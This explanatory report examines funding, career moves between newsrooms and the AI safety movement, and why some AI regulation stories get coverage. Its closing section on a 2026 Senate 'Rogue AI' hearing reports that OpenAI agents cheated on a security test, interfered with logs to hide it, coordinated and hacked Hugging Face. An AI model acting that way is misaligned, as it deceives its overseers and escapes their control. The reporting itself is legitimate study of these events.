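There are so few fellows that a study could easily miss a small bias in their coverage. Suppose that 30% of a typical AI reporter's stories are about safety, and that individual reporters commonly differ from that by 15 percentage points. A study comparing the 16 fellows of 2025 with 16 colleagues could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 points or more, such as 45% rather than 30%. Combining the classes of 2024, 2025 and 2026, about 43 fellows in all, would lower that threshold to roughly 9 points.

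A fellow may also look biased because of how an editor assigns stories. An editor who already has someone covering product launches, for example, may give the fellow the safety stories.

Even a good comparison would not show what caused a difference. To separate the effect of the money from that of selection, researchers could follow reporters whose host outlets later hired them, such as Understanding AI's reporter. If a reporter's stories changed when the centre stopped paying, the payment had probably influenced them. If the stories stayed the same, any bias came from the person or the training. To measure selection and training, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one and found work in journalism anyway. The centre could easily help because it holds the scores from its work tests.

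If fellows wrote more about safety than their colleagues, critics would call it bias and the centre would call it filling a gap in the coverage, and both could be right. The error checks and the choice of people quoted would be more informative than the subject count, because they show whether the stories were accurate and fair.

### OpenAI's own money for newsrooms

OpenAI also pays newsrooms. Most of the money it has announced goes through the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news, and the Lenfest Institute, which runs the programme for larger newspapers.

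| Recipient | Year | Cash | Credits for OpenAI's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project | 2023 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Lenfest Institute (OpenAI's half) | 2024 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| American Journalism Project | 2026 | $5 million | $3 million |
| Lenfest Institute | 2026 | $5 million | $5 million |

The total is $33 million, somewhat more than the Tarbell Center has received from all its donors. But nearly half of the $33 million is in credits, which cost OpenAI less than their face value. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reports another deal, from 2025, in which OpenAI helped pay for Axios' expansion into Pittsburgh, Kansas City and other cities.

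None of this money pays for reporting about AI. The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) describes tools for translation, fundraising and searching public meetings. According to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026), the Lenfest programme has put full-time AI engineers into 11 newsrooms for two years each and refuses newsrooms that mainly want to replace human reporters. So OpenAI has much less influence than the Tarbell Center over which AI stories get written and who writes them.

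The funding may have more influence through self-censorship. OpenAI is one of the main subjects of AI coverage, and a newsroom that has built its archive search and donor emails on free credits has something to lose by criticizing the company. The technology chief of *The Philadelphia Inquirer* said he would much rather process images with the credits "than on my own dime". Processing his newsroom's 270,000 archive photographs at about five cents each would have cost some $13,500, which a paper could find elsewhere if it had to. Dependence on the tools is probably the bigger problem, since it continues after the credits run out.

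OpenAI's executive in charge of content told Axios that the company supports these programmes because they "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". That is a point of view about AI, just as the safety movement's is. The Pulitzer Center, which itself takes foundation money for AI reporting, suspects worse motives and argues that technology leaders want access to the core work of journalism and sometimes control over it.

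Axios handles the conflict of interest better than most outlets. At the foot of its article on OpenAI's local news money, it disclosed that OpenAI has a licensing agreement with it, helps fund its local expansion and gives it AI tools, and that "Axios has editorial independence". The Tarbell Center makes the same promise, and an outsider would find either hard to check. In September 2026, well after the deal, Axios still gave Jacob Coxon plenty of room to accuse OpenAI of recklessness. To test for bias, researchers could compare Axios's coverage of OpenAI before and after 2025 with that of an outlet that took no money from the company.

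## Careers between safety communication and journalism

Money and staff both link newsrooms to the organisations they cover. Some journalists leave to speak for AI safety groups or their funders, some effective altruists become journalists, and AI companies also recruit from newsrooms. Most of the people involved list these moves in their own biographies. Critics and defenders disagree about how much the moves affect coverage.

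### Shakeel Hashim

Hashim has moved from journalism to communications and back. He had been a news editor at *The Economist* and had worked at the technology site Protocol before the Centre for Effective Altruism hired him to run its communications in September 2022. He wrote on the movement's forum that nobody there had previously had communications as their main job, and that then "other events proved to be attention-stealing". He presumably meant the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's business two months after he was hired. He was also frustrated that most reporters who wrote critically about the movement never asked it for comment.

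He later advised AI safety groups on communications. For about a year he also sent a private weekly news summary to hundreds of people who worked on AI, some of them in government. In 2024 the Tarbell Center made him a journalist in residence, and he opened the summary to the public as *Transformer*, which he still edits.

In his launch post for Transformer, Hashim listed his conflicts of interest. The Tarbell Center supported him, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) partly funded the centre and also funded a lot of AI safety advocacy. He said neither organisation controlled what he wrote, "but the potential for bias is there". He also disclosed his former job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, his advice to safety groups, and his opinions, including that governments need to regulate AI.

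This disclosure is better than the usual one-line version because it describes the funder's aims as well as naming it. The main gap is that he didn't name the safety groups he had advised, or say whether they paid him or when he stopped. Someone reading a *Transformer* story about a safety group can't tell whether the group is a former client. The newsletter's 2025 rules don't settle whether consulting work that ended years ago needs disclosing.

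The current "about" page of Transformer lists Shakeel Hashim's job at the Centre for Effective Altruism but not his advisory work. It also lists him on the Tarbell Center's leadership team. In late 2024 he told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, that he was the center's grants director as well as a journalist in residence. So he was helping to fund other reporters while covering the same subject himself.

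His years as a press officer may have made *Transformer* stricter about sourcing. Its rules forbid reporters to attribute a press officer's words to "a source familiar", a common way of disguising a company's own account as inside information.

Hashim is the only one of the newsletter's six staff whose biography lists a job at an effective altruist organisation. The managing editor came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the *Guardian*, and the Washington reporter used to cover crypto policy. Three of the six, including Hashim, once worked at Protocol, which closed in 2022. Newsroom friendships explain that overlap at least as well as shared ideology.

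### From newsrooms to the largest funder

Coefficient Giving has hired at least four senior journalists since 2024.

| Journalist | Last newsroom job | Joined | First or current role at the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naina Bajekal | Executive editor, *Time* | July 2024 | Director of communications |
| Dylan Matthews | Senior correspondent, Vox | December 2025 | Grantmaker for economic growth |
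| Elbert Ventura | Executive editor, Vox | April 2026 | Senior editorial and communications officer |
| Bryan Walsh | Senior editorial director, Vox | August 2026 | Senior editor and writer |

Bajekal spent a decade in journalism, most of it at *Time*. She edited more than 30 cover stories there and launched the TIME100 AI, a list of influential people in AI, according to Coefficient Giving's *Naina Bajekal*. She also oversaw the magazine's technology coverage, according to Talking Biz News' *Naina Bajekal*. She could therefore speak with authority about how newsrooms work when she answered Semafor's questions about the Tarbell fellowship. But *Time* had also hosted fellows, so she was defending an arrangement that had benefited her old employer.

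The other three had all worked on Future Perfect, Vox's section inspired by effective altruism. Ventura was its founding editor (Coefficient Giving, *Elbert Ventura*). Matthews hosted its podcast and spent 12 years at Vox (Roush, 2025, *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*). Walsh had already written *End Times* (2019), a book about existential risks, and also spent 15 years at *Time* and worked at Axios (Roush, 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*).

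A reporter who hopes for a job at a foundation might go easy on it, but this is less of a concern here because these three worked on a section that was open about its point of view. They probably agreed with much of what the foundation does long before it offered them jobs. Matthews doesn't work on AI. Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews* describes grants across the foundation's programme on abundance and growth.

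The bigger problem may be for the staff still at Future Perfect, who would have to investigate their former boss's new employer if Coefficient Giving made a bad grant.

Nathaniel Popper was a technology correspondent at *The New York Times*, spent six months in 2024 researching AI on a Tarbell residency, and then became an editor at Bloomberg, without taking an advocacy job along the way. Hashim told Filan about a resident, apparently Popper, who was switching from crypto to AI and used the time to build sources. Tarbell in effect paid for a career change. Editors have more influence over coverage than reporters do because they assign stories, but Popper already had a long career and was presumably harder to mould than a new graduate.

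### From effective altruism into reporting

Kelsey Piper joined the effective altruism movement before she became a journalist. She founded Stanford's effective altruism group as a student and ran the writing team at a recruitment company before joining Vox in September 2018, according to EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper*. She had first heard rumours of Vox's Future Perfect at an effective altruism conference. In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk to the movement, Piper said that she, Matthews and Vox co-founder Ezra Klein were all effective altruists.

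Piper was just as clear that Future Perfect was not an effective altruist project. She said that if GiveWell turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts, the section would cover it in detail. Bankman-Fried's exchange failed three years later, in November 2022. Within days, Vox published his private messages to Piper, in which he insulted regulators and played down his own talk about ethics. His family foundation had awarded Future Perfect a grant that year. Publishing the messages is good evidence of the section's independence, though by then few effective altruists wanted to defend him.

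Other parts of the 2019 talk are more awkward. Asked whether the section did any good, Piper pointed out that donors who cited Vox had given about $250,000 through GiveWell in 2018. She also invited effective altruists to email her when an article seemed likely to cause problems. As an example, she worried that readers of AI coverage would conclude that careless tech companies just needed regulation, when the technical problems might remain even under strict rules. That's a sensible point about accuracy, but she was also thinking about a story's effects on a cause, which most reporters are trained not to do.

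Piper now covers AI for The Argument, which hired her for its launch in August 2025 (Semafor, *The left gets a new publication*). Her biography on The Argument's *The Team* page mentions Future Perfect but not effective altruism. The Argument's backers include Dustin Moskovitz (The Nation, 2025), so his money helps pay one of the best-known reporters to come out of the movement.

Garrison Lovely is a less clear case. He worked at the consultancy McKinsey, wrote a cover story about it for *The Nation*, and became a freelance journalist. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he "radicalized to the Left and Effective Altruism around the same time". But his published biography lists no job at an effective altruist organisation, and he has written about prisons and management consulting as well as AI.

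In his newsletter, Obsolete, Lovely rejected the theory that an astroturf campaign made Jacob Coxon's thread spread. He discloses a grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund on the newsletter's "about" page. His argument about Coxon doesn't depend on his funding, but readers should know about the grant when they weigh the argument.

Garrison Lovely also held a residency at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. The network's page *Garrison Lovely* gives his book's subtitle as *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence*. Lovely now gives it as *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*, which adds a call to action.

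### From newsrooms to AI companies

AI companies hire journalists too, and can pay them far more. Jack Clark wrote about technology for Bloomberg and The Register before he became OpenAI's policy director and then co-founded Anthropic. In 2016 his editor at Bloomberg, Barr, told him that joining OpenAI was a bad idea. Barr's *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* (2025) calls him an AI billionaire. Clark still writes his newsletter, *Import AI*, which has more than 100,000 readers a week according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, compared with the 6,000 subscribers *Transformer* had in 2025.

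Hashim disclosed his conflicts and kept covering the subject. *On Joining OpenAI*, published in the newsletter Artificial Ignorance, describes a stricter approach. After joining OpenAI to help outside developers, the newsletter's writer kept publishing technical essays but dropped the weekly news roundups, because commentary on AI news could too easily turn into promotion. The stricter rule made sense because the writer was still employed by OpenAI, whereas Hashim had already left the Centre for Effective Altruism.

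Anthropic had a communications team of about 20 in May 2025 and was looking for journalists and documentary makers, according to Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* (2025). It also wanted specialists, such as biologists who could explain their field to the public. The following summer, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI advertised for someone to shape how it explained its safety work to outsiders. According to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*, the job included "exercising judgment about which details matter", which a good editor also does, but for the reader instead of the company.

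In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought the daily technology talk show TBPN. Sam Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company, and Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that the show would keep its editorial independence. But OpenAI also announced that the TBPN team would report to Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House aide, in its strategy department. One of the hosts, Jordi Hays, welcomed "moving from commentary to real impact". TBPN's hosts now answer to an executive of a company they cover, which is a much weaker firewall than that of the Tarbell Center, whose fellows answer to editors the centre doesn't employ.

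### Why people move

Journalism is shrinking, and many people leave because they have to. Some of the reporters who lost their jobs at Voice of America now work in a supermarket or a coffee shop, according to Straight Arrow's *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes others who are paid to train AI models. Compared with these jobs, writing for a well-funded foundation looks attractive even to someone with no strong views about AI.

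The pace of the work also wears people down. A week before Piper started at Vox, someone showed her that one of its writers had published six articles in the previous week. She spent about an hour checking the other writers' output and was relieved to find that most had published three or four. Residencies and grants appeal to journalists partly because they give them more time.

People who come from effective altruism often have a different motive, since the movement encourages its members to choose careers by how much good they do. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives this sort of career advice, was asking journalists about their work as early as 2015, in an article by William MacAskill (EA Forum, 2021). Its 2019 interview *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* describes competition as the reason for the many quick political pieces that attract clicks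 after a few hours' work. It also covers how hard it is to get a job like Piper's.

Piper later helped others enter the field. When Future Perfect advertised for three one-year fellows in 2021, Piper told applicants in *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring* that they didn't need a background in journalism. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, held a Future Perfect fellowship and now reports for *Transformer*. Fellowships like this bring in people with technical knowledge, and they favour people who already care about the section's subjects.

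### Better sources and shared assumptions

The best argument for these careers is that insiders know whom to call and what to ask. In May 2024 Piper reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms. Many of those leaving around then were worried about safety, which gave an advantage to a reporter they trusted.

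The same contacts can also shape a reporter's assumptions. Hashim told Filan that most journalists treated talk of human-level AI as a strange belief held by interesting people, or as marketing. He thought the talk was sincere, which Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic confirmed when they backed Coxon in 2026. But Hashim gave the interview at a workshop for alignment researchers where, he said, some people were discussing the possibility of such AI by the end of 2025. He thought this was unlikely, and it didn't happen. A reporter who mostly meets people like this could come to see their forecasts as normal without checking them.

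Hashim also said that he uses *Transformer* to explain good arguments that specialists know but haven't put simply. He had just done this for compute thresholds, rules that apply to an AI model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it. This is useful, but a press officer does the same for a client. One way to tell the difference is whether *Transformer* explains the best arguments against such thresholds as carefully.

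### The comparison with politics

Journalists have long moved in and out of politics. Jay Carney left his job as *Time*'s Washington bureau chief in 2008 to work for Joe Biden, became President Obama's press secretary and later ran public affairs at Amazon. George Stephanopoulos went the other way, from the Clinton White House to ABC News. Foundations outside the safety movement have similar ties to the press. The technology journalist Jacob Ward appears on CNN while leading the Omidyar Network's residency for reporters.

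Most research on the "revolving door" deals with officials who become lobbyists. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of Congress hadn't suddenly changed, so clients must have been paying partly for their connection to the senator.

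The same question applies to an editor who joins a foundation. Coefficient Giving's former journalists will become less useful as their old colleagues leave the newsrooms if it is paying for their contacts, but not if it is paying for their writing and editing. Ventura's and Walsh's job titles suggest that they write and edit, and Bajekal's work clearly involves both. Four hires are far too few for a study like the economists', and a journalist's value to a foundation is harder to measure than a lobbyist's fees.

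Political journalism also shows the risk of leaving ties undisclosed. Stephanopoulos's work for Bill Clinton was public, and ABC's audience got used to it. In 2015 he had to apologise for covering the Clinton Foundation without mentioning on air that he had donated $75,000 to it. Hashim's years at the Centre for Effective Altruism are also public, and his critics can judge them for themselves. If anything causes him similar trouble, it will more likely be his work advising safety groups he hasn't named.

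## Why some AI regulation stories get attention and others do not

Reporters with good contacts in the safety movement may hear about an AI bill early, but their editors usually don't want the story. Legislators write far more AI bills than any newspaper could follow, and most die in committee without national coverage. A few, such as California's SB 1047, are debated in opinion columns, celebrity letters and long arguments on X. A bill's potential impact explains surprisingly little of this difference in attention.

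### What editors look for

A bill is a list of definitions and duties that takes months to pass, but a reporter needs a new event to write about, and ideally someone who is angry about it. Votes and vetoes help because they happen on a specific date and one side loses. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring states from regulating AI, and that count became shorthand for the whole issue. When a second attempt to bar them began that autumn, *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited it.

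A bill's chance of passing has much less effect on how much attention it gets. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building data centres until Congress had made AI safe. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim gave the bill "virtually zero chance of becoming law" and complained that it did not define "safe". He still led that week's newsletter with it, because two of the most famous politicians on the American left had proposed it and he doubted that their allies cared much about extinction. The same issue reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was open to negotiating over the White House's AI plan. Her position could affect what Congress passes far more, but it got one line at the top and a few more in the policy section.

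The editor also needs a reporter with enough time to check what a bill does. The reporter has to read it, call lawyers who disagree about it, and start again when the legislature amends it. If a desk has only one AI reporter and that work takes three days, the desk can't cover other AI news during that time.

### Why product launches usually win

Launches and funding deals are much easier to cover than state bills, because companies give reporters material that a state senator's office rarely can. The company chooses the date, writes the announcement and supplies an executive to quote, and readers can often try the product themselves. A funding round also provides a large number for the headline.

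When Filan asked Hashim in late 2024 why there wasn't more AI journalism, Hashim blamed newsrooms' lack of money. He added that they needed time to build AI desks and that the subject was moving faster than they could hire. AI reporters had told him they wanted to cover much more than they had time for. Filan wondered why AI had no equivalent of the trade newsletter that gives pig farmers pork statistics. Hashim answered that technology had become so important that general newspapers and sites such as The Verge and TechCrunch had taken on that job. Filan suggested that many readers of those sites are also shoppers who want to hear about the newest phone. If so, reporters used to writing for them will naturally treat a new AI model as another product.

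Hashim's other explanation was that journalists doubted human-level AI was possible. He thought this doubt was reasonable, since technologists have often promised to change the world and failed, but he wanted reporters to explore the possibility as a hypothetical. Filan had noticed that magazines would publish sympathetic profiles of people who feared AI, yet he had not seen a big newspaper column on whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would handle an AI catastrophe better. One appeared a few days after they spoke. A journalist can write a profile by accepting only that its subject is sincere, but writing a column like that requires treating the catastrophe as a real possibility, which Hashim said most journalists weren't ready to do.

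Bills about catastrophic risk run into the same problem. A reporter covering a law on deepfakes can interview a victim, but the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent have not happened. It is easier to write about the fight over the bill, which reporters can cover whether or not the danger is real. This probably explains why so much coverage of these bills is about lobbying.

Hashim has a stake in this argument, because he was helping to run a nonprofit that raises money by arguing that the press neglects AI. Independent research only partly supports him. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of English-language news about generative AI, which found that coverage spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. So regulation can make news when there is an event to report. The study also found that American outlets paid more attention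 to business and new technology, while British and Australian outlets concentrated more on regulation and security.

Company news can outnumber policy news even in a newsletter about AI politics. The issue of *Transformer* that led with the data centre ban had roughly 25 items under "industry", including three new Microsoft models and a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI. It had eight under "policy" and six under "influence", which covers lobbying and campaign money. One issue is a tiny sample, but its editor was trying to cover regulation.

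### The specialist press

Specialist publications report the steps that general newspapers skip, such as draft texts, committee hearings and amendments. Roll Call covers Congress, FedScoop covers federal technology, and Bloomberg Government and MLex sell regulatory news to companies and law firms. Their readers are few but include many of the people who write and fight over the laws.

*Transformer* serves much the same audience, but philanthropic money lets it publish its reporting for free. Hashim relaunched it in September 2025 with more staff, an opinion section and longer reported articles. One of the first stories after the relaunch was about tracking the location of advanced chips to stop smuggling, an idea that has support from both parties in Congress but not from trade groups. According to *We're hiring a Head of Audience*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, the newsletter had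 more than 11,000 subscribers and had grown particularly in Washington. It was paying for advertising on LinkedIn and hoped to pass 20,000 subscribers by the end of 2026.

Those are small numbers. Jacob Coxon's resignation post got 11,000 views about every eight seconds on its first day. *Transformer* is relying on who its subscribers are, and its late 2025 job advertisement, *We're hiring a policy reporter*, claims senior officials in the American and British governments and leaders at every major AI company as subscribers. The advertisement also names eight large outlets that had cited the newsletter, including *The New York Times*, *Politico* and Axios, but not how often or for what. It was written to attract applicants, and outsiders can't check the subscriber list. It also asks for a reporter "sympathetic to Transformer's core mission and views", so the newsletter probably chooses its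 policy stories with those views in mind.

A small newsletter can influence larger outlets by publishing a document they have only described, or by making a connection that other reporters repeat. It can also spend days checking claims that busier reporters just quote, as Hashim did during the fight over SB 1047.

### SB 1047, the bill that everyone argued about

California's SB 1047 became famous in 2024 mainly because of who opposed it and what they said, though few Californians would ever have dealt with it directly. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and remain able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe.

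Some opponents, including people at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their software. They based this on a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's safety. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so the clause did not cover honest mistakes. Legislators later removed it.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had taken money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the bill in *Fortune* that August. She argued that it would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers, and that programmers would hesitate to build on a model with a "kill switch". By then the bill required a shutdown ability only for copies that the developer still controlled, so programmers could have kept using the copies they had downloaded. Her broader worry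 was more reasonable, because a company that might have to answer for what strangers did with a modified copy of its model would think harder before giving the model away.

Hashim reported on the lobbying against the bill and worked with Garrison Lovely on an article about what he called "very misleading claims" by Andreessen Horowitz and Li. He told Filan that people had been arguing about the claims on Twitter and that he wanted a properly reported account of them. He said the article got "quite a lot of attention".

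This work was useful because readers who see two sides quoted against each other can't tell which has read the bill. Both writers also had sympathies with one side. Hashim had declared in *Transformer*'s launch post that AI needed regulating, and funding from the Tarbell Center gave him time for the work. A critic could fairly ask whether he looked as hard for exaggeration among the bill's supporters. But anyone could check the bill's text to see whether it punished honest mistakes.

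Much of the bill's exposure came from opinion pages. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 open letters, answered Li in *Fortune* later in August and defended the bill as a reasonable minimum. Exchanges like this suit short-staffed editors because two famous people supply the conflict and the story needs little reporting. Other famous people then took sides. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and more than 100 actors, directors and other entertainers urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

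Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that got the most attention, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The attention may not have caused the veto, since big technology companies would have lobbied him anyway, but it made his decision a national story whichever way he went.

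### SB 53, the bill that passed more quietly

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. *Transformer* relaunched with articles that included Celia Ford's report on the bill, which the publication introduced as essential reading on one of the most important AI bills in the country. Journalists had opposition to report, but there were no Hollywood letters and much less of a public fight.

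Wiener had removed most of what made the earlier bill a good story. SB 53 was mainly a disclosure law, and some large developers already published the safety plans it required. Wiener also drew on a report from a group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice on AI rules after the veto. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the best-known academic critic of the first bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, which made it difficult to present the bill as a battle between California and the AI industry.

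SB 53 was quiet but also a much weaker law, so its passage doesn't show that quiet bills do better. Weak bills attract less opposition, so they tend to be both quieter and easier to pass. Campaigners who want strong rules can't keep a bill quiet just by avoiding reporters, because their opponents have every reason to contact the press.

### The leaked order on state laws

After the 99 to 1 vote, the fight over preemption (a federal override of state laws) might have continued in committee negotiations, out of public view, but a leak returned it to the news. On 19 and 20 November 2025, several outlets obtained a draft executive order from President Trump that would set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws.

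Leaks appeal to editors because the documents are secret, new and quotable. Macias (2025), in *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*, told Fox News readers that the draft was six pages long and labeled "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft". FedScoop highlighted a plan to restrict funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". A White House official told Bloomberg Government that talk of possible orders was speculation until an official announcement (*State AI Laws to Be Targeted in Trump Executive Order*, 2025). This standard reply does little to slow a story when reporters at rival outlets have the same document.

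Advocates moved quickly too. MLex (2025) published a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, at 00:06 GMT on 20 November, still the evening of the 19th in Washington. Its president, Brad Carson, called the draft "obvious overreach" and cited the 99 to 1 vote. An advocate who can supply a short, angry quotation within hours has a good chance of appearing in the next day's articles, while a careful analysis a week later will probably miss them.

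The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already reported on the draft executive order when *Transformer* became the first to publish its full text, in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. *Transformer* also pointed out that the plan to attack state laws as unconstitutional interference with interstate commerce closely resembled an idea Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* repeated the point and credited Hashim, so the newsletter's reporting did spread, but only to another specialist publication. Fox News, Bloomberg Government and FedScoop had seen the draft themselves and didn't need *Transformer* for the main story.

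The leak brought publicity but didn't stop the policy. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), the White House appeared to pause the order, but Trump signed one on 11 December after Congress had again failed to act. The title had changed from "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" to the blander "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". An official expecting headlines would probably prefer the new title, but whether the bad press prompted the change is a guess.

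By August 2026 the White House had adopted a framework for AI but kept the text secret. Hashim argued in *A secret AI framework won't work* that outside experts could improve the framework and check that officials were following it if they could read it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed freedom of information requests, and a group of Democratic senators demanded access. Until someone leaks or releases such a text, journalists can write about the secrecy but can say little about the rules.

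### What counts of AI coverage show

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the famous bills. Researchers have also counted large numbers of AI stories, but they have mostly sorted them by type of risk rather than by whether they concern regulation.

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched a database of online news for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, from outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They could download 31,252 articles. GPT-4o, an AI model, picked out 12,385 that described harms and sorted the harms into seven types. On a test sample, its sorting closely matched the researchers' own, scoring 0.90 out of 1.

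American outlets wrote most often about economic, social and environmental harm, which appeared in 37.3% of their articles about AI's harms. Misuse by criminals, propagandists and other bad actors came next at 31.1%, a smaller share than in any of the other five countries. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20%. That category is closest to the safety movement's concerns, but it combines fears of human extinction with complaints about weak chatbot guardrails.

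In the United States, the harms an outlet covered varied clearly with its politics. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from the most right-leaning outlets, compared with 40.2% for those just right of centre. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from the most right-leaning outlets and 36.2% from the most left-leaning. Right-leaning outlets often worried that governments would make AI "woke", while left-leaning ones often worried that AI would spread far-right propaganda. The right-leaning group contributed only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so its percentages are less certain.

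*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, measured existential risk separately in a larger sample from 27 countries. It found that 7.2% of 16,312 articles about AI's harms mentioned existential risk. About 51% mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 33% mentioned legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Societal risks came up about seven times as often as existential risk, although critics of the safety movement often complain that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Environmental damage did get less coverage than extinction, at 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% to 6.8%), which fits badly with the idea that AI doom is a left-wing cause.

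These figures are rougher than those for the six countries. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 against the human coders and put about 15% of the test examples in a plainly wrong category. The researchers therefore analysed only the six types of risk that the model could recognise reliably and dropped the others, including AI governance, the category closest to regulation. Both studies also lost most of their articles to paywalls and dead links, so they probably under-represent subscription newspapers, including some with full-time AI reporters.

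Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics each read a share of the 74 and recorded the topic and the kind of risk. Ten pieces were mainly about regulation, compared with 16 about ethics and nine about risk.

| Study | Material | Pieces analysed | Sorted by | Nearest measure of existential risk |
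|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Online news, 2022 to 2024 | 12,385 | GPT-4o | 20.0% of US articles (system safety and failures) |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Online news, 2022 to 2024 | 16,312 | GPT-4o | 7.2% (existential risk) |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, Sweden | Opinion pieces, 2000 to 2023 | 74 | Three academics | 14.9% (long-term risk) |

The Swedish study is more useful on who gets published. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces and politicians only 14. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the 11 pieces on it, and one mathematician wrote four of them. One persistent author can therefore supply a large part of a small country's debate on extinction. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the study as agenda-setting research, but they did not measure what readers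 thought. They rely instead on earlier Swedish work, which found that people came to see an issue as more important after the traditional news media had covered it more.

All three samples end by October 2024, before SB 53, the leaked order and the Hugging Face hack. A count from 2026 would almost certainly include more coverage of AI systems escaping control, because that had happened by then.

### A Senate hearing and a viral post

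Witnesses presented plenty of new evidence at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September 2026. They included Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. Three weeks earlier, Coxon's thread had reached well over 100 million views, though it contained no new evidence.

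Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter described what OpenAI's agents had done before and during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a security test. Some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could no longer interpret, and Hobbhahn replied "minus 12 months," meaning that they had reached that point a year earlier.

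Zvi Mowshowitz noticed a "distinct lack of coverage" on Twitter of a two-and-a-half-hour Senate hearing and supposed that nobody wanted to sit through it. He hadn't watched it either, and relied on notes by Tenobrus, a pseudonymous user who had written little at first because he assumed others would cover it. These are two people's impressions of Twitter. Specialist reporters did attend the hearing, and Roll Call, Tech Policy Press, Broadband Breakfast and IAPP all published articles within two days.

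Length is only part of the explanation, because a hearing can always be cut into clips, and a campaign group, The Midas Project, did compile a list of video highlights. Famous congressional hearings usually have an executive as a witness, but Sam Altman had declined to appear, so the senators questioned people who broadly agreed with them. Tenobrus thought every senator wanted tougher liability and new laws. The senators did disagree about China. Joni Ernst warned that it wouldn't pause if America did, while Gallego doubted that Beijing would let AI agents run wild. But Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing closed without agreement on next steps, so editors had no vote or decision to put in a headline. The Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census also held the hearing a day after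 Trump announced his voluntary accord with the AI companies, and presidents generally get more coverage than subcommittees.

Coxon's post was weaker evidence than Painter's testimony but a much better story. It took seconds to read and featured a young man giving up his job, two named companies and a sentence about everyone dying.

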